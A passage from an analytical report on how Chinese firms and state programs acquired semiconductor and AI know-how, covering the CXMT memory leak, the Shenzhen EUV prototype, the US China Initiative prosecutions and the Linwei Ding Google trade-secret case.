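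CXMT's share of the DRAM market rose from 1 percent in 2022 to 7.6 percent in the first quarter of 2026, making it fourth. Prosecutors estimate that Samsung lost 5 trillion won of sales in 2024 alone. The estimate depends heavily on assumptions about what CXMT would have sold without the leak, and prosecutors had reason to present a high figure.

### The former ASML engineers in Shenzhen

ASML is the only company that sells extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which cost about $250 million and weigh 180 tons each. Lasers inside the machine hit molten tin 50,000 times a second, turning it into a plasma that gives off EUV light, and extremely precise mirrors focus that light onto the silicon. ASML told Reuters that it has never sold an EUV machine to a customer in China.

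Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that a team of former ASML engineers had completed a prototype in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen in early 2025. The main account came from two anonymous people with knowledge of the project. The Chinese government runs the project, and Huawei coordinates a network of companies and state institutes with thousands of engineers.

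The recruiters looked especially for recently retired engineers born in China, who know sensitive details but face fewer restrictions than current staff. Two Chinese employees still at ASML said Huawei had approached them since 2020. Reuters connects the hiring to a national drive that began in 2019 and offered signing bonuses and housing subsidies like Qiming's. One recruit also received an identity card in a false name and found former ASML colleagues working there under aliases. Two other sources said China gave Chinese passports to some naturalized citizens of other countries and let them keep their foreign ones, which Chinese law forbids.

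The recruits' experience made it possible to reverse-engineer ASML's machines, according to the two main sources. One recruit was Lin Nan, the former head of light source technology at ASML, whose team at a Shanghai institute filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months. The project also needed many people who had never worked abroad. About 100 recent graduates take apart and rebuild lithography components while a camera films each desk, and those who reassemble a part get a bonus.

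The prototype fills nearly an entire factory floor and produces extreme ultraviolet light, but by December 2025 it had not made a working chip. The mirrors are the main obstacle. ASML buys its optics from Germany's Zeiss, so an ASML engineer can know how a mirror has to perform without knowing how to make one. The project has salvaged parts from older ASML machines and used export-restricted components from Japan's Nikon and Canon. A Chinese Academy of Sciences institute in Changchun integrated the light into the prototype's optical system, but the optics still need a lot of work. In early 2025 the institute was advertising "uncapped" salaries for lithography researchers with doctorates, plus research grants of up to 4 million yuan.

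The government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, while people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic. Jeff Koch, a former ASML engineer who is now an analyst, told Reuters that the project is technically feasible and that China benefits from knowing that EUV works. ASML built its first EUV prototype in 2001, but the technology did not produce commercial chips until 2019.

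### Chinese chipmaking in late 2026

*Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) reports that the EUV prototype had not yet produced any chips in August 2026. In October, a Shanghai startup, Langdao Silex, presented a separate EUV light source that it said used 90 percent Chinese components. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reports that the light source's power and long-term stability remain major problems and that mass production is three to five years away. A weak light source takes longer to expose each wafer, so a factory makes fewer chips with the same expensive machine.

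Experts interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can build a viable EUV machine within the next decade. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, suspects that China's announcements of progress are partly meant to persuade Washington that export restrictions are futile. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) uses ASML's history to estimate that China will reach commercial-scale EUV production in the late 2030s, about 11 to 14 years after the Shenzhen prototype. ASML took 18 years to go from prototype to commercial scale. Low, Turner and Dean point out that ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers, and China cannot hire all of their engineers.

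China has made more progress with older machines. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) reports that mass production of immersion DUV machines, the most capable kind before EUV, has begun, with deliveries to major Chinese chipmakers planned for this year. James puts Chinese output at five lithography machines a year, compared with 130 for ASML. China still accounted for about 16 percent of ASML's net sales in the first half of 2026, so its factories continue to expand with foreign equipment.

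CXMT plans to launch a server memory chip by the end of 2026 with a smaller cell design that fits 50 percent more cells into the same area, according to *CXMT's new DRAM tech to test Korean memory makers' dominance* (Nam, 2026). Samsung and SK Hynix have this design only on their roadmaps, so CXMT cannot have copied it from a 2016 production recipe, although its engineers may have learned from foreign research in other ways. Nobody has yet confirmed how many of the chips work, whether customers have approved them or when they will ship.

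### Rules against poaching

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted what "US persons" may do for advanced Chinese chip plants. The term covers American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, American companies, and anyone in the United States. They need a license to ship, service or support equipment and materials for these plants, even if the items contain no American technology. The rule originally applied to plants making logic chips of 16 or 14 nanometers and below, DRAM of 18 nanometers and below, and flash memory with at least 128 layers. Asia Business Daily's *China Secretly Strives to Secure Overseas Semiconductor Talent Amid US Pressure* describes the rule as keeping Americans from working at advanced chip companies in China. Within days of the rule, ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers in China.

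The rule's DRAM threshold matched the generation CXMT was trying to produce, but the rule would have done little to stop the company's Korean engineers. It applies to them, to Liang and to the former ASML staff only if they are American citizens or permanent residents, or work from the United States. It also came years after Park and Liang had moved. The rule is more relevant to Qiming's American-trained recruits, some of whom may have green cards.

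Taiwan had to use civil law against Liang. But in May 2022 its legislature made it a crime, punishable by up to 12 years in prison, to pass secrets about core national technologies to a hostile foreign power. It also required people working on state-funded core technology to get permission to travel to China. In March 2025 Taiwan's Investigation Bureau announced that it was investigating 11 Chinese companies for illegal recruitment. It accused SMIC of using a company registered in Samoa to open a disguised office in Taiwan.

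South Korea's industrial technology law makes it a crime to send designated national core technologies abroad, and its courts have imposed prison terms. Prosecutors sought 20 years for Kim, the former Samsung department head who ran CXMT's first development team (DIGITIMES, February 2025), but the court gave him seven, which an appeals court reduced to six. The Supreme Court then ruled that each transfer of secrets between accomplices is a separate crime (Financial News, *Supreme Court of Korea Cracks Down*, 2026). At his retrial in April 2026, Kim received six years and four months and a fine of 200 million won (Asia Business Daily, *'Semiconductor Technology Leak to China'*). Jeon got seven years that same month, which an appeals court cut to five in October (이, *'CXMT 유출 혐의' 전직 삼성맨 2심 징역 5년 선고*, 2026). Prosecutors charged ten people in December 2025, including former Samsung engineers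 and an executive. Park is still in China, and Interpol has issued a notice for his arrest.

Other Korean cases have ended in shorter sentences. *Ex-SK Hynix employee gets 18 months for leaking chip secrets* (Wang, 2026) describes a man who leaked image sensor technology while seeking work at Chinese companies, including Huawei's chip unit. In another case, a researcher gave wafer-polishing technology to a Chinese company after missing a promotion. Seoul Shinmun reports that the appeals court upheld his prison term and increased those of his accomplices.

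The Korean courts acted long after the technology had left. Park copied the recipe in 2016, investigators found the photographs in 2022, and CXMT had been selling the resulting chips for about three years when Jeon was convicted. Recruits can also recruit others. Bizhankook reports that a former head of DRAM development at CXMT brought together Korean specialists in mechanics, electronics and chip processes at a new Shanghai equipment company that would supply CXMT. Son and colleagues want courts to be able to ban the use of leaked technology before an indictment, though a Korean order would be hard to enforce in a factory in Hefei. They also argue for better pay and longer careers for engineers at home, and the judges in Jeon's first trial questioned whether Samsung had paid its staff enough for keeping its secrets.

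Civil judgments are hard to enforce in China too. In 2019 ASML won an $845 million judgment against a former engineer it accused of stealing trade secrets. He declared bankruptcy and, according to court documents, still operates in Beijing with government support. The Dutch government is developing rules for screening people who work with sensitive technology.

Even when theft of trade secrets is proven, courts may not hold the Chinese company responsible. Former employees of Micron's Taiwanese subsidiary took its DRAM secrets to the Taiwanese chipmaker UMC, which was developing memory with China's state-owned Fujian Jinhua. UMC pleaded guilty in the United States and paid $60 million, while Fujian Jinhua was acquitted.

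### Recruitment, equipment and local work

The four ingredients played different roles in the three cases:

| | SMIC's 7-nanometer chips | CXMT's 18-nanometer DRAM | Shenzhen EUV prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| State recruitment | No role in published accounts | No role in published accounts | Large: a state project and state bonuses |
| Company pay and posts | Large: senior posts and a team from Samsung | Large: at least double Samsung pay | Some: Huawei's recruiters |
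| Purchased equipment | Essential: foreign DUV machines | Essential: a 1.5 trillion won order | Essential: secondhand and restricted parts |
| Local work | Printing finer patterns with older machines | Adapting the recipe over seven years | Light source and optics, still unfinished |

State talent programs probably contributed least to what China can already manufacture. SMIC and CXMT attracted their most important recruits with jobs and company money. The state's influence was larger than the first row suggests, because Chinese governments have invested heavily in both companies, and that money helped pay the salaries. But this was ordinary industrial policy, which did not require a talent program.

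Foreign engineers cost little compared with equipment or process development. If CXMT had paid ten people 3 billion won each, the total would have been 30 billion won, or 2 percent of its equipment order and slightly less than 2 percent of what Samsung spent to develop the process. The engineers mattered because they told the company what to buy and how to use it. Crediting them with a fixed percentage of the gain would be a mistake, since neither the recipe nor the machines could have produced memory chips alone.

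The Shenzhen EUV project has had state backing, generous bonuses and people who helped build the original machines, but it still lacks the mirrors it needs. SMIC and CXMT could buy their equipment and hire people who knew how to run it, while the EUV team has to make its equipment first. The supply of optics and machines is therefore probably a tighter constraint on China's next generation of AI chips than the supply of experienced engineers.

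## The China Initiative and the prosecution of talent program members

South Korea and Taiwan prosecuted engineers who took secrets to Chinese companies. The United States did too, but it also prosecuted university scientists who left Chinese jobs and money off their grant paperwork. Both kinds of U.S. case were part of the China Initiative, a Justice Department program that ran from 2018 to 2022. Lewis's *Criminalizing China* reports that Attorney General Jeff Sessions said at its launch that Chinese economic espionage was increasing rapidly.

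The China Initiative covered much more than talent recruitment. The Department of Justice (2021) listed goals ranging from foreign bribery cases to the 5G supply chain. They included prosecuting trade secret theft and dealing with "non-traditional collectors", the department's name for researchers in universities, laboratories and defense companies whom it believed China was co-opting into transferring technology.

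### Two kinds of case

Prosecutors bring theft cases under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, which requires them to prove that the defendant knowingly took a trade secret. If they also prove that the defendant meant to benefit a foreign government, the crime becomes economic espionage, and the maximum sentence rises from 10 years to 15. That intent is hard to prove. In August 2026 a judge threw out the espionage convictions of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, but let his theft convictions stand, according to ChinaTechNews' *Federal Judge Reverses Ex-Google Engineer's Conviction in AI Trade Secrets Case* (2026).

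Nondisclosure cases are based on what scientists report when they apply for federal grants. Applicants must list other jobs and sources of funding so that the agency can see whether someone else is already paying for the work or has a claim on their time. If the list is incomplete, prosecutors can charge a false statement, and if grant money followed, they can also charge wire fraud, on the theory that the scientist obtained the money by deception. Neither charge requires proof that knowledge went to China, but prosecutors must show that the scientist knew the answer was wrong and that the omission was material, meaning that it could have influenced the agency's decision.

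In *The China Initiative* (2020), a review of the initiative's second year, the Department of Justice argued that hidden ties still did harm because concealment prevents universities from screening for conflicts of interest and commitment. The department also wrote that talent contracts usually required recruits to publish in the Chinese sponsor's name, let the sponsor claim intellectual property rights in their results and recruit other researchers. Adam Hickey, a senior official in the department's National Security Division, conceded that the recruits' research might not be a trade secret.

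Unlike a theft conviction, a nondisclosure conviction is not good evidence that the defendant tried to transfer protected knowledge, because it shows only that the defendant hid a relationship.

### How many cases there were

There is no official total of China Initiative cases because the Department of Justice never defined what counted as one. *Watch Out for Unexplained Changes in the DOJ Online Report*, by the Asian American advocacy group APA Justice, notes that the department's web page listed 71 prosecutions in June 2021. The group identified 24 scientists among the defendants in 23 of those cases.

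Reporters at MIT Technology Review built the most complete database of China Initiative cases. By December 2021 they had found 77 cases and at least 150 defendants, according to The Daily Northwestern (2025), and about three-quarters of the cases had not produced a conviction. Yu (2024), in *Criminalizing China to Criminalizing the Chinese*, puts the number of individual defendants at 148. MIT Technology Review classed 130 of them, or 88 percent, as of Chinese heritage.

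The three-quarters figure is not a failure rate, because many defendants were in China, beyond the reach of an American court, and other cases were still waiting for trial. The defendants in China included the four military officers whom the department charged with hacking the credit agency Equifax, and a former University of Florida professor who had left before his indictment and not come back. Some of the cases waiting for trial later ended in convictions. The telecommunications company Huawei, which the department first charged in 2019, was not convicted until November 2026 (Jeyaretnam, 2026, *China's Huawei Convicted in U.S. Over Bank Fraud, Iran Ties*).

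The Justice Department's own figures show that the mix of cases shifted. In the two years after the initiative's launch, the department charged more than ten cases of trade secret theft with some link to China, five of them as economic espionage. In the second year, it charged ten academics with fraud, false statements, tax offenses, smuggling and other crimes, and had convicted three of them by November 2020.

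The department also said that about 80 percent of all its economic espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state. It brings only a few such cases a year, so a handful of charging decisions can change that percentage a lot. The percentage also depends on where investigators look. Peter Toren, a former federal prosecutor who now defends scientists, told ASBMB, the American biochemists' society, that the increase in cases came from both increased American spending on China investigations and more aggressive Chinese theft.

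The 88 percent figure has a similar problem. A program about China will mostly charge people with ties to China, and Chinese talent programs recruit mainly from the diaspora, so the share would likely be high even if every prosecutor were fair. Comparing how courts and prosecutors treat people accused of similar conduct would give better evidence of bias. Kim (2021), in *Racial Disparities in Economic Espionage Act Prosecutions*, attempted this for the Committee of 100, an organization of prominent Chinese Americans. The data cover 253 cases and 384 individual defendants from 1996 to 2021, according to the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions' *Racial Profiling under the Economic Espionage Act*, and Kim used names as a proxy for ethnicity. Convicted defendants with Asian names received much longer sentences on average than those with Western names. Some of that difference could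 be due to more valuable secrets, or to Asian defendants more often facing the more serious espionage charge.

### Six cases

Six prosecutions became the main evidence in the argument over the initiative. The first four defendants in the table were professors, and the last two worked for companies.

| Defendant | Employer | Chinese tie | Main charges | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charles Lieber | Harvard | Thousand Talents contract | False statements, tax | Convicted in 2021 |
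| Anming Hu | University of Tennessee | Part-time professorship in Beijing | Wire fraud, false statements | Acquitted in 2021 |
| Gang Chen | MIT | Alleged contracts, posts and awards | Wire fraud, false statement, bank account | Charges dropped in 2022 |
| Franklin Tao | University of Kansas | Alleged post at Fuzhou University | Wire fraud, false statement | Convicted in 2022, all convictions overturned by 2024 |
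| Xiaorong You | Coca-Cola and Eastman Chemical | Thousand Talents award | Economic espionage, theft | Convicted in 2021 |
| Xiaoqing Zheng | General Electric | Talent plan recruit | Economic espionage, theft | Convicted in 2022 |

### Charles Lieber

Lieber, a nanotechnology expert, led Harvard's chemistry department. Between 2008 and 2019 his research group received more than $15 million from American agencies, including the Defense Department and the National Institutes of Health. In 2012 he signed a three-year Thousand Talents contract with Wuhan University of Technology without telling Harvard. The contract offered up to $50,000 a month, up to $150,000 in living expenses and more than $1.5 million for a laboratory in Wuhan, according to the Department of Justice's *Harvard University Professor Convicted of Making False Statements and Tax Offenses*.

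Years later, in April 2018, Lieber falsely told Defense Department investigators that nobody had asked him to join Thousand Talents, and in January 2019 he caused Harvard to give the NIH a similar denial. He had also left his Wuhan income off his tax returns and failed to report a Chinese bank account that, by his own estimate, held about $200,000. A jury convicted him on all six counts in December 2021. The IRS's *Former Harvard University professor sentenced for lying about his affiliation* (2023) gives the sentence as the two days he had already spent in jail, six months of home confinement, a $50,000 fine and $33,600 in restitution. Prosecutors, who never charged him with passing secrets, had asked for 90 days in prison.

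Lieber moved to Shenzhen in April 2025. Reuters (2026) found that he now directs i-BRAIN, a state-funded institute that works on electronics for the human brain. The institute has its own ASML lithography machine, whereas at Harvard he shared equipment in a center with more than 1,600 users a year. He can also use a neighboring facility with 2,000 primate cages. A colleague from Harvard has joined him. While he was under court supervision, judges had approved at least three trips to China, one of them for "employment networking".

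Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, calls Lieber "Exhibit A" for the weakness of American legal tools, because the government got the conviction it wanted and Lieber went to China anyway. Emily de La Bruyère, of the hawkish Foundation for Defense of Democracies, argues that the punishment did nothing to stop the larger trend. The prosecution may also have increased the transfer, which would weaken any argument by supporters of denial policy that the case shows a need for tougher laws. Before his arrest, Lieber was a Harvard professor whose contract in Wuhan had ended years earlier. Afterward, he had a criminal record and little prospect of running another large American laboratory, and China offered him a better laboratory than the one he had lost. Nobody can know whether he would have moved without the case, but it gave him less to lose by leaving.

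### Hu, Chen and Tao

The case against Hu, a nanotechnology researcher, began when FBI agent Kujtim Sadiku opened an investigation based on a mistaken tip that Hu belonged to Thousand Talents. Hu denied it in an April 2018 interview, and Sadiku believed him. Hu also mentioned in the interview that he had grants from NASA, which Congress bars from funding work with China, and Sadiku kept investigating. Sadiku later testified that he had not been familiar with NASA grants. This account comes from the judge's opinion in *United States of America v. Anming Hu* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Tennessee, 2021).

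Prosecutors had evidence that Hu had not disclosed a job in China. His contract with Beijing University of Technology paid about 30,000 yuan ($4,700) for each month he worked there and required him to work at least two months a year. On six disclosure forms between 2013 and 2019, he answered "no" when his American university asked about outside employment, and he left the job off his tenure application.

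Other evidence was hard to reconcile with a plan to hide the Beijing job. Hu's annual reports to the university listed papers that named both of his affiliations, and neither of the two investigating agents had read all of them. When he prepared a proposal for a NASA-funded laboratory, he sent his American collaborators a letter of support from a scientist at the Beijing university. The university's rules gave outside payments of more than $10,000 as an example of a conflict. Two months' pay in Beijing came to about $9,400, and the provost conceded that a part-time summer job paying less than $10,000 would not have been a conflict. In its training slides on the NASA restriction, the university also told staff that it did not regard its own faculty as "entities of China".

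The jury could not agree, and in September 2021 Judge Thomas Varlan acquitted Hu instead of allowing a second trial. Arnold & Porter's *Engineering Professor Acquitted in Latest Setback to DOJ's "China Initiative"* (2021), a law firm's analysis, explains that Hu had done the research NASA paid for, so prosecutors could not show that he meant to cheat the agency. They also failed to prove that he knew the restriction covered Chinese universities, because neither his contracts nor the university's guidance mentioned this. The University of Tennessee reinstated him with tenure and gave him $300,000 to restart his research, according to Fox News' *Tennessee university reinstates professor acquitted of ties to China*.

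A grand jury indicted Chen, an MIT engineer, in January 2021 on charges of failing to tell the Department of Energy about contracts, appointments and awards from Chinese institutions. A year later, prosecutors concluded that they could not sustain the charges, and a judge dismissed them before trial. Thomas, who covers science policy for the American Institute of Physics, called the dismissal one of a growing number of failures in such cases. Yu quotes Chen as saying afterward that "in the end, you're treated like a spy."

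Tao, a chemist, fared worst of the three. Investigators relied on a former colleague who had quarreled with him over authorship and had allegedly threatened to accuse him of spying unless he paid her $300,000, according to Times Higher Education's *Kansas chemist gets final acquittal in China ties case*. A jury convicted him in April 2022 of wire fraud and of making a false statement to his university about Fuzhou University. The trial judge threw out the fraud convictions that September because Tao, like Hu, had done the work the agencies paid for. In July 2024, after Tao had been on unpaid leave for years, an appeals court overturned the last conviction, finding no evidence that his statement to the university could have influenced a federal funding decision.

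The Chinese ties in these three cases were real, but the government lost mainly because its proof of deception or materiality was weak. It won some stronger cases. Song Guo Zheng, a rheumatologist, pleaded guilty to lying to federal authorities, received 37 months in prison and had to repay more than $3.4 million to the NIH. James Lewis, a West Virginia University physicist with a Thousand Talents contract, admitted defrauding the university. Turab Lookman received five years' probation and a $75,000 fine for making a false statement to the Department of Energy.

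### You and Zheng

Xiaorong You, a chemist, had access at Coca-Cola and then at Eastman Chemical to formulas for BPA-free coatings for the inside of drink cans. BPA is a chemical that worries health regulators, and companies had spent nearly $120 million developing the coatings. She copied the formulas and planned with a local partner to set up a company in China that would use them. The plan included state money from the start, and the partners won Chinese government grants for the company, including a Thousand Talents award for You.

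A jury convicted her of economic espionage, theft and wire fraud in April 2021 after a twelve-day trial, and a judge later sentenced her to 14 years. In 2023 an appeals court upheld the convictions but ordered a new sentence because of how the judge had calculated the financial loss.

Zheng was an engineer at General Electric who worked on turbine seals and had business interests in the same field in China. He encrypted company files, hid them in the code of a digital photograph of a sunset and emailed the picture to himself. A jury convicted him in March 2022, and he received two years in prison. The sentences differed sevenfold for the same type of crime, partly because American judges consider the estimated value of what a defendant stole.

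These cases are the clearest evidence that a talent program can reward theft. Scientists get grants for bringing a technology home, and the officials who award the grants have reason to prefer technologies that already work. The department's list also includes a married couple, Yu Zhou and Li Chen, who stole research on childhood diseases from an Ohio hospital. Prosecutors said Chen received benefits from the Chinese government in exchange, and the couple had to pay $2.6 million in restitution.

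None of the three thefts involved AI, and prosecutors could have brought the cases under ordinary trade secret law without a special initiative. The Justice Department had for years been charging people with stealing secrets for China. An earlier study by Kim found that the share of Economic Espionage Act defendants who were Chinese rose from 17 percent before 2009 to more than half afterward.

### Scientists who left and scientists who stayed

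Yu Xie, a sociologist at Princeton, and several colleagues studied the initiative's effect on other scientists in *Caught in the Crossfire*, published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in 2023. They used the affiliations on more than 200 million papers to find researchers with Chinese names who began publishing in the United States and later moved abroad. Departures were already rising before 2018 and rose faster afterward. According to a summary by the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, departures increased by 75 percent after the initiative, and about two-thirds of those who left went to China.

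They also surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin with tenured or tenure-track jobs at American universities. About 72 percent did not feel safe as academic researchers, 42 percent were afraid to conduct research, and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had held federal grants, 45 percent wanted to avoid applying for more.

The survey is good evidence that some scientists were afraid, but weaker evidence of how many, since frightened scientists had more reason to answer. The migration figures do not show how much the prosecutions contributed to a jump in departures after 2018, because the trade war, visa restrictions, the pandemic and larger Chinese research budgets all came in the same years.

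In 2018 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) began writing to universities about grant recipients whom it suspected of hiding foreign ties. Science magazine reported in 2023 that the agency had raised concerns about 246 scientists, 81 percent of whom identified as Asian, and that 103 of them had lost their jobs. Universities handled most of these cases privately. The scientists who lost their jobs were more than four times as many as those APA Justice found among the Justice Department's defendants, so a count of prosecutions misses most of the pressure on researchers.

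Ruixue Jia, Margaret Roberts and two colleagues published their analysis of the investigations in 2024, also in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences. They followed more than 113,000 American scientists from 2010 to 2021 and compared those who had worked with partners in China before the investigations with those who had worked with partners in other countries. Both groups had international careers, and the pandemic disrupted both. After 2018 the scientists with Chinese partners became less productive than the others, and the gap was wider when the analysis accounted for the influence of their papers. It was also wider in fields that had depended more on NIH money and Chinese collaboration, where any effect of the investigations should be strongest. The study can't fully separate fear of investigators from the practical difficulty of working with China during the pandemic, when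 its borders stayed closed longer than most.

Most Chinese scientists nevertheless stayed. Simon (2026), in *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest*, cites National Science Foundation data showing that 83 percent of Chinese citizens who earned American science and engineering doctorates between 2017 and 2019 were still in the country in 2023. That is only slightly below the rates for earlier graduates, and Sheehan and Zhuang found a similar pattern among AI researchers. The initiative probably drove away some scientists and reduced joint work without causing an exodus.

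US-China collaboration on AI research was weakening relative to the two countries' output long before Sessions's announcement. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) compares the number of joint papers with the number expected from each country's total output. The number of joint US-China papers kept growing, but it has fallen further behind the expected number since the 2000s.

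### The case for the initiative and its end

The FBI defended the program by pointing to the size of the problem. Its director, Christopher Wray, said in 2020 that the bureau was opening a new China-related counterintelligence case nearly every ten hours, or almost 900 a year. Lewis cites Wray's June 2020 statement that more than 2,000 active investigations led back to the Chinese government. Counterintelligence agents often want to watch or disrupt an operation rather than take it to trial, so the small number of prosecutions does not refute Wray's claim, but it leaves outsiders with little means of checking it.

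The Justice Department could also point to results outside the courtroom. In the summer of 2020 the FBI interviewed Chinese researchers whom it suspected of hiding military affiliations on their visa applications, and the government closed China's consulate in Houston. The department says a large number of undeclared researchers with military ties then fled the country. Prosecutors had charged six people but dropped most of the cases in July 2021. If the department's account is right, the interviews did more to remove such researchers than the trials could have.

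The Daily Northwestern reports that Allison Lerner, a former inspector general of the National Science Foundation, rejected the view that nondisclosure was a trivial offense. Her argument has force, since an agency cannot judge a conflict it does not know about. *DOJ's China Initiative under scrutiny as cases fall apart* (Axios, 2022) describes a compromise position that the Justice Department should have separated research integrity cases from espionage cases. Combining them made a professor with an unlisted summer job look like a spy and made the department's record against actual thieves look worse than it was.

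Matthew Olsen, who took over the National Security Division in late 2021, reviewed the program and ended it on February 23, 2022. In his speech, *Countering Nation-State Threats* (Olsen, 2022), he said that genuine security concerns had driven the department's actions, but that grouping the cases under one name had created a "harmful perception" that the department applied a lower standard to people with ties to China. He acknowledged that the grant cases had frightened scientists whom the country wanted to attract. The division would now supervise such cases itself and consider the evidence of intent, materiality and a link to national or economic security before deciding on criminal charges. The prosecutions of Hu and Chen would have been hard to justify under these criteria. Under the new policy, scientists who corrected their own past omissions could generally expect to avoid prosecution.

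The College Fix, a conservative news site, reported that the change concerned Republicans, and the party has since tried to reverse it. In September 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to create a "CCP Initiative," named after the Chinese Communist Party, in the National Security Division. The Senate did not take it up before that Congress ended. In 2025 House appropriators tried again, using their report on the department's funding to call for restoring the program, but such reports do not have the force of law. The House Homeland Security Committee (2025) makes the broader case for urgency with another of Wray's comparisons, that Chinese hackers would outnumber the FBI's cyber staff by at least 50 to 1 even if those staff worked only on China. This supports more cybersecurity but has little bearing on whether to prosecute professors over grant forms. In May 2026 Reuters still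 described the initiative as a program that the Biden administration had wound down.

### Disclosure rules and malign programs

Congress and the White House had meanwhile been rewriting the rules for scientists. In January 2021, a presidential memorandum required funding agencies to standardize their disclosure forms, and a defense law required applicants for federal research money to list all their current and pending support. The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 created the legal category of a malign foreign talent recruitment program.

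An arrangement has to meet two conditions to be malign. First, somebody in a foreign country must offer the researcher something of value in exchange for at least one of these:

- transferring intellectual property or other nonpublic information without authorization;
- recruiting other researchers into the program;
- taking a job or setting up a laboratory or company abroad in violation of the terms of a US grant;
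- accepting a contract that the researcher cannot end except in extraordinary circumstances;
- doing work that duplicates a US-funded project or limits the researcher's ability to carry it out;
- applying for the foreign government's research money on behalf of the foreign institution;
- leaving the US employer or funder out of the acknowledgments, against its rules;
- hiding the arrangement from the US employer or funder;
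- having a conflict of interest or commitment that breaks the terms of a US grant.

Second, the sponsor must be a country of concern (China, Russia, Iran or North Korea), an organization based in one of them, or an institution or program on a Pentagon list. The kind of talent contract the department described in 2020 would usually qualify because it required the recruit to bring in others.

Joining such a program is still not a crime, but the act makes members ineligible to work on federally funded research projects. When they apply, and every year during the grant, researchers must certify that they do not belong to such a program. Their universities must certify that they have told staff about the rule. The National Science Foundation began enforcing these requirements in May 2024. A researcher who certifies falsely can lose the grant, be barred from further funding or be taken to court.

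The new rules fix two of the weaknesses that caused the earlier prosecutions to fail. A professor who signs a specific statement every year will find it hard to claim, as Hu could, that nobody had explained the restriction. Because membership now disqualifies an applicant by law, a false answer about it is clearly relevant to the agency's funding decision, which the appeals court could not say of Tao's answer. In most cases the agency can also enforce the rules without a trial, by refusing funding.

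The department now often pursues the institution instead of the scientist. Under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money it paid because of false information, the Van Andel Research Institute in Michigan had already paid $5.5 million in 2019 over Chinese grants to two of its researchers. Stanford paid $1.9 million in 2023 to settle claims that it had not disclosed foreign support for faculty. The Cleveland Clinic paid $7.6 million in 2024 over undisclosed foreign support for one of its researchers, three years after prosecutors dropped their criminal case against Qing Wang, who had worked there. These settlements give universities a strong reason to check their employees' declarations. They may also give them a reason to discourage harmless work with China, since a university can be held liable for a missed disclosure but faces no penalty for preventing a collaboration.

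These rules apply only to people who work on federal research grants. Most people who build frontier AI models work for companies and don't need these grants, so they can accept a foreign title or contract without certifying anything to a federal agency. If one of them takes company secrets along, prosecutors still have to rely on the trade secret laws they used against You and Zheng.

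## The case of Linwei Ding and Google's AI secrets

Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on its supercomputing data centers. Prosecutors charged him under trade secret law alone because they accused him of taking company secrets rather than misleading a federal agency. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of theft and economic espionage. The FBI called it the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage. Less than seven months later the judge threw out the economic espionage part of the verdict, largely because Ding sought help from the Chinese state only after he finished copying the files.

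### From Google to Shanghai Zhisuan

Prosecutors dated the first copying to May 21, 2022. Ding pasted the contents of Google's internal documents into the notes application on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. This probably made the copying harder to spot, since each upload was a new file instead of a Google document. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* gives the government's total as 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages, by the spring of 2023. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* gives a total of more than 2,000 pages, probably because it counts only pages that contained trade secrets.

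In June 2022, a few weeks after the first upload, Ding was discussing becoming chief technology officer of a young Chinese technology company. Prosecutors said he owned 20 percent of its stock, according to Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025). While still employed by Google, he was in China from late October 2022 to late March 2023 and met investors there to raise money for the company.

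By early 2023 Ding was also founding a company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, and serving as its chief executive. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. MiraclePlus, a Beijing venture capital firm with a startup program, gave Zhisuan seed money in return for a stake.

In late 2023 Ding applied to a talent plan in Shanghai, one of many local schemes alongside China's national programs. He wrote that he would help China reach computing capabilities "on par with the international level". An internal Zhisuan memo also described marketing to public universities and city governments.

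In December 2023, while Google was investigating him, Ding downloaded the files from the cloud to his own computer. He resigned less than two weeks later. Tucker's (2024) *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms* reports that federal agents arrested him in Newark, California, in March 2024 on four counts of theft. Eleven months later, a grand jury expanded the case to 14 counts. The Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National* lists seven categories of secrets, with one count of theft and one of economic espionage for each.

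### What the files covered

Training a large AI model takes thousands of chips working on one calculation. Each chip handles part of the work and keeps exchanging results with the others, so a slow connection can delay all of them. The jury found that Ding had taken secrets from several layers of the system Google built for this work.

Some of the files described Google's Tensor Processing Units, the AI chips it designs for itself, and its systems built around graphics processing units, the more general chips that most of the industry uses. Others covered the software that lets the chips communicate and the software that makes thousands of them work as one supercomputer. Still others described the SmartNIC, a network card Google designed to move data quickly between machines. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that some of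 the chip blueprints were meant to give Google an edge over Amazon and Microsoft and make it less dependent on Nvidia.

The software might have been worth more to a Chinese startup than the chip designs, because a company with the designs would still have needed a factory able to make the chip, and China has few of those. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026) points out that Ding also had access to software that gets more work out of each graphics processor, so that a model needs fewer of them. That would be useful in a country that cannot freely buy the best chips. But Google wrote much of this software for its own chips and network, so an engineer would have had to adapt it to whatever hardware Zhisuan could buy.

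### The two offenses

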